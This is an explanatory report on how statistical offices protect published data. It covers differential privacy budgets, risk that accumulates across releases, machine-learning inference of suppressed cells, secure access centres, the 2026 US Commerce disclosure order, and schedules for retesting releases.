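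An old survey technique has a privacy budget, ε, of about 1.1. Each respondent tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. The probability of saying yes is therefore 3/4 for someone whose true answer is yes and 1/4 for someone whose true answer is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and ε is its natural logarithm.

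The same rule limits how sure an intruder can become that a person is in the data, because the odds can rise by a factor of at most e^ε.

| Budget ε | Largest factor | Highest possible belief, starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 98% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

These are upper limits, and a real attack may achieve far less. Statisticians disagree about how to interpret them. Sanchez, Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar (2025), in *Understanding Differential Privacy*, say that above a budget of 4 or 5 differential privacy offers "privacy in name only". At the Barcelona meeting they also challenged small budgets, having found that disclosure risk under the same small budget varied considerably with the data and with how the intruder adapted the attack. They want offices to test each release, whatever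 its budget.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez add that publishing individual records requires much more noise than publishing averages, so offices and companies raise the privacy budget to keep the data useful. They report budgets above 50, citing a Census Bureau document, and say that most of these users see no need to test the result. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data (2025)* calls for a precise definition of a small budget.

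Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, answers that privacy risk is hard to judge under any method, and that differential privacy only makes the difficulty visible. The same budget can also have very different effects. If a program asks for someone's favourite among 3,790 emojis and protects the answer with the coin-toss budget of 1.1, it reports the true choice less than 0.1 percent of the time. Reporting the truth three times in four, as the coin tosses do, would take a budget of 9.33. Cyffers also argues that risk measures based on known attacks are unlikely to stay valid as machine learning improves.

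That last point is the best reason to use differential privacy against learned linkage, but it holds only while the privacy budget is small. At a budget of 10 or more, the guarantee limits an intruder so little that the office has to test the release like any other. The release may still be well protected, as the Census Bureau found when it attacked its own 2020 system.

### Releases that are safe only on their own

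Most disclosure checks cover one release at a time. A person may be in two k-anonymous files, in a group of ten records in each. If both files give exact income and only one income appears in both groups, the records with that income are almost certainly the person's. Differential privacy makes it possible to track the total privacy loss across releases, because their budgets add up. Ten yearly releases about the same people, each with a budget of 1, have a total budget of 10.

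In *Data Privacy in the AI Era and Implications for Survey Practice*, Lin and Slavković describe an office that publishes exact state totals and later publishes protected county figures from the same data. The county figures may meet their own privacy standard, but the two releases can reveal more together. Lin and Slavković expect this kind of risk to accumulate as AI tools make it easier to reuse and combine releases.

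A suppressed cell can sometimes be estimated from an earlier release. Suppose a table gives turnover by industry in one region. In 2026 the office suppresses mining, and also printing so that nobody can work out mining by subtraction. Subtracting the other industries from the published total still gives £98 million for the two combined. In 2025 the office published both figures, £44 million for mining and £50 million for printing. If their shares of the combined turnover have not changed, mining is now 98 × 44/94, or £45.9 million. If the true figure is £47 million, this estimate is only 2.4 percent too low.

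A learned model can use many more clues. Ritchie and Smith compare recovering a suppressed cell to repairing a damaged pixel in a video, where a program uses the neighbouring pixels and the frames before and after. In a table, the program would use related cells and earlier years. A model might also estimate a factory's output from public data on air quality, weather and traffic. Ritchie and Smith warn that if an office ignores what it suppressed in previous years, programs that "barely even count as AI" could spot the unusual gaps.

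Such predictions are never exact, and adding sources gives the program far more possible models to search. But cell suppression is an old and weak defence. Lin and Slavković cite studies from 2010 and 2026 that found strong deficiencies in it.

An office can measure this risk by training a model on its published tables, including those from earlier years, and checking how close the predictions come to the suppressed values. An intruder can check predictions only against published cells. Suppressed cells often depend on one or two firms and change more from year to year, so the intruder will probably overestimate the model's accuracy. To run the test, the office needs a list of everything it has released about the same people or firms, including special tables for individual customers.

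### Controlling who sees the data

The other option is to keep the data detailed and restrict who uses them. A learned linkage method is of little use without a file of names to link to, and a secure research centre can keep such files out. France's Secure Data Access Center (CASD), for example, works offline.

Checking results is laborious, and machine learning can help. According to the United Nations programme, CASD introduced a system in 2023 that flags exports likely to break its confidentiality rules. The system learned from experts' past decisions to accept or refuse exports. It showed promise, though its precision could improve.

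Access is also slow and unequal. Hu and Bowen note that users of some US federal data must be citizens, submit a research proposal, pass an extensive background check and work in a secure environment. *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), a critique by the Association of Public Data Users (APDU), warns that rural communities often lack both a nearby centre and the staff to use one.

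Contracts and penalties work best on people the office can identify. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified them. An intruder who weighs the expected fine would multiply its size by the chance of getting caught, so a £10,000 fine with a 1 percent chance of detection adds £100 to the expected cost of an attack. A licensed researcher also risks their career. Someone who downloads an open file and links it at home leaves no trace, and may live in another country.

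Access controls therefore cannot protect open releases, which have to be safe whoever uses them. Many offices publish a coarse file for everyone and keep a detailed one for approved users, as the UK did with its energy data. The open file still needs its own linkage test. That test should also cover what the two files reveal together, because an intruder might have used the detailed one.

### Where the agencies stand in 2026

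In the United States, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) limits the methods that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis can use. The order, which took effect on 4 June, makes coarsening (which includes rounding, grouping and ranges) the preferred method, allows suppression only as a last resort and bans noise. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), published in August, classifies swapping and synthetic data as noise.

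The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish moving the American Community Survey, its largest household survey, to the new methods by 2029. It will not change products it has already published. Outside researchers who work in its secure centres may still use other methods if they add a disclaimer that their views are their own.

Officials say the order will make statistics more accurate. APDU replies that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding, and that small places will lose data. Kansas has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 people. Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that the public may also get less data for drawing voting districts. Johnson and Bowen say in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves towards the 1980 census standards,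 which the Bureau has called insufficient.

In August, Bureau leaders told a statistics conference that they were not discontinuing any products, according to Hart (2026) in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*. That month, APDU said the survey's one-year figures were delayed indefinitely. In September, North Carolina's state budget office, NC OSBM (2026), pointed out that the order had left most decisions open, including which products it covers.

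Coarsening would protect people well against learned linkage if the Bureau made the groups large enough. But without noise or swapping, every count the Bureau publishes in full is exact, and exact counts for small areas made the 2010 reconstruction possible. Suppression, the fallback, is the method most vulnerable to prediction from related tables.

European offices described a wider choice of methods at the Barcelona meeting in October 2025. The ONS mostly relies on rounding and minimum counts for results that leave its secure centres, but allows noise for some datasets. Statistics Netherlands presented work on social networks, because the growing amount of searchable personal information is putting pressure on its criterion for microdata. Whatever method an EU office chooses, the EDPB's draft test still requires the chance of identification to be insignificant.

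### When to test again

Neither the Commerce order nor the Bureau's August explanation specifies how often to retest a release. The order requires an evaluation of the laws that apply to each product before publication, but that evaluation does not test whether anyone can be identified in the product. The ICO and the EDPB advise organisations to review their assessments from time to time.

Some events should prompt a new test regardless of schedule, such as a new public register or data leak that covers the same people, another release from the same survey, or a better linkage method. An annual test also seems reasonable for detailed open files, given how quickly language models became better at identifying people from interviews. Coarse tables with large groups can go longer between tests.

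Retesting takes much less work if the office keeps the protected file, the outside data, the code and the list of true matches from the first test. It can then run a new method on them in a day or so. If the new method re-identifies too many people, the office can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, but it can take the file down, warn its licensed users and publish the next edition with less detail.
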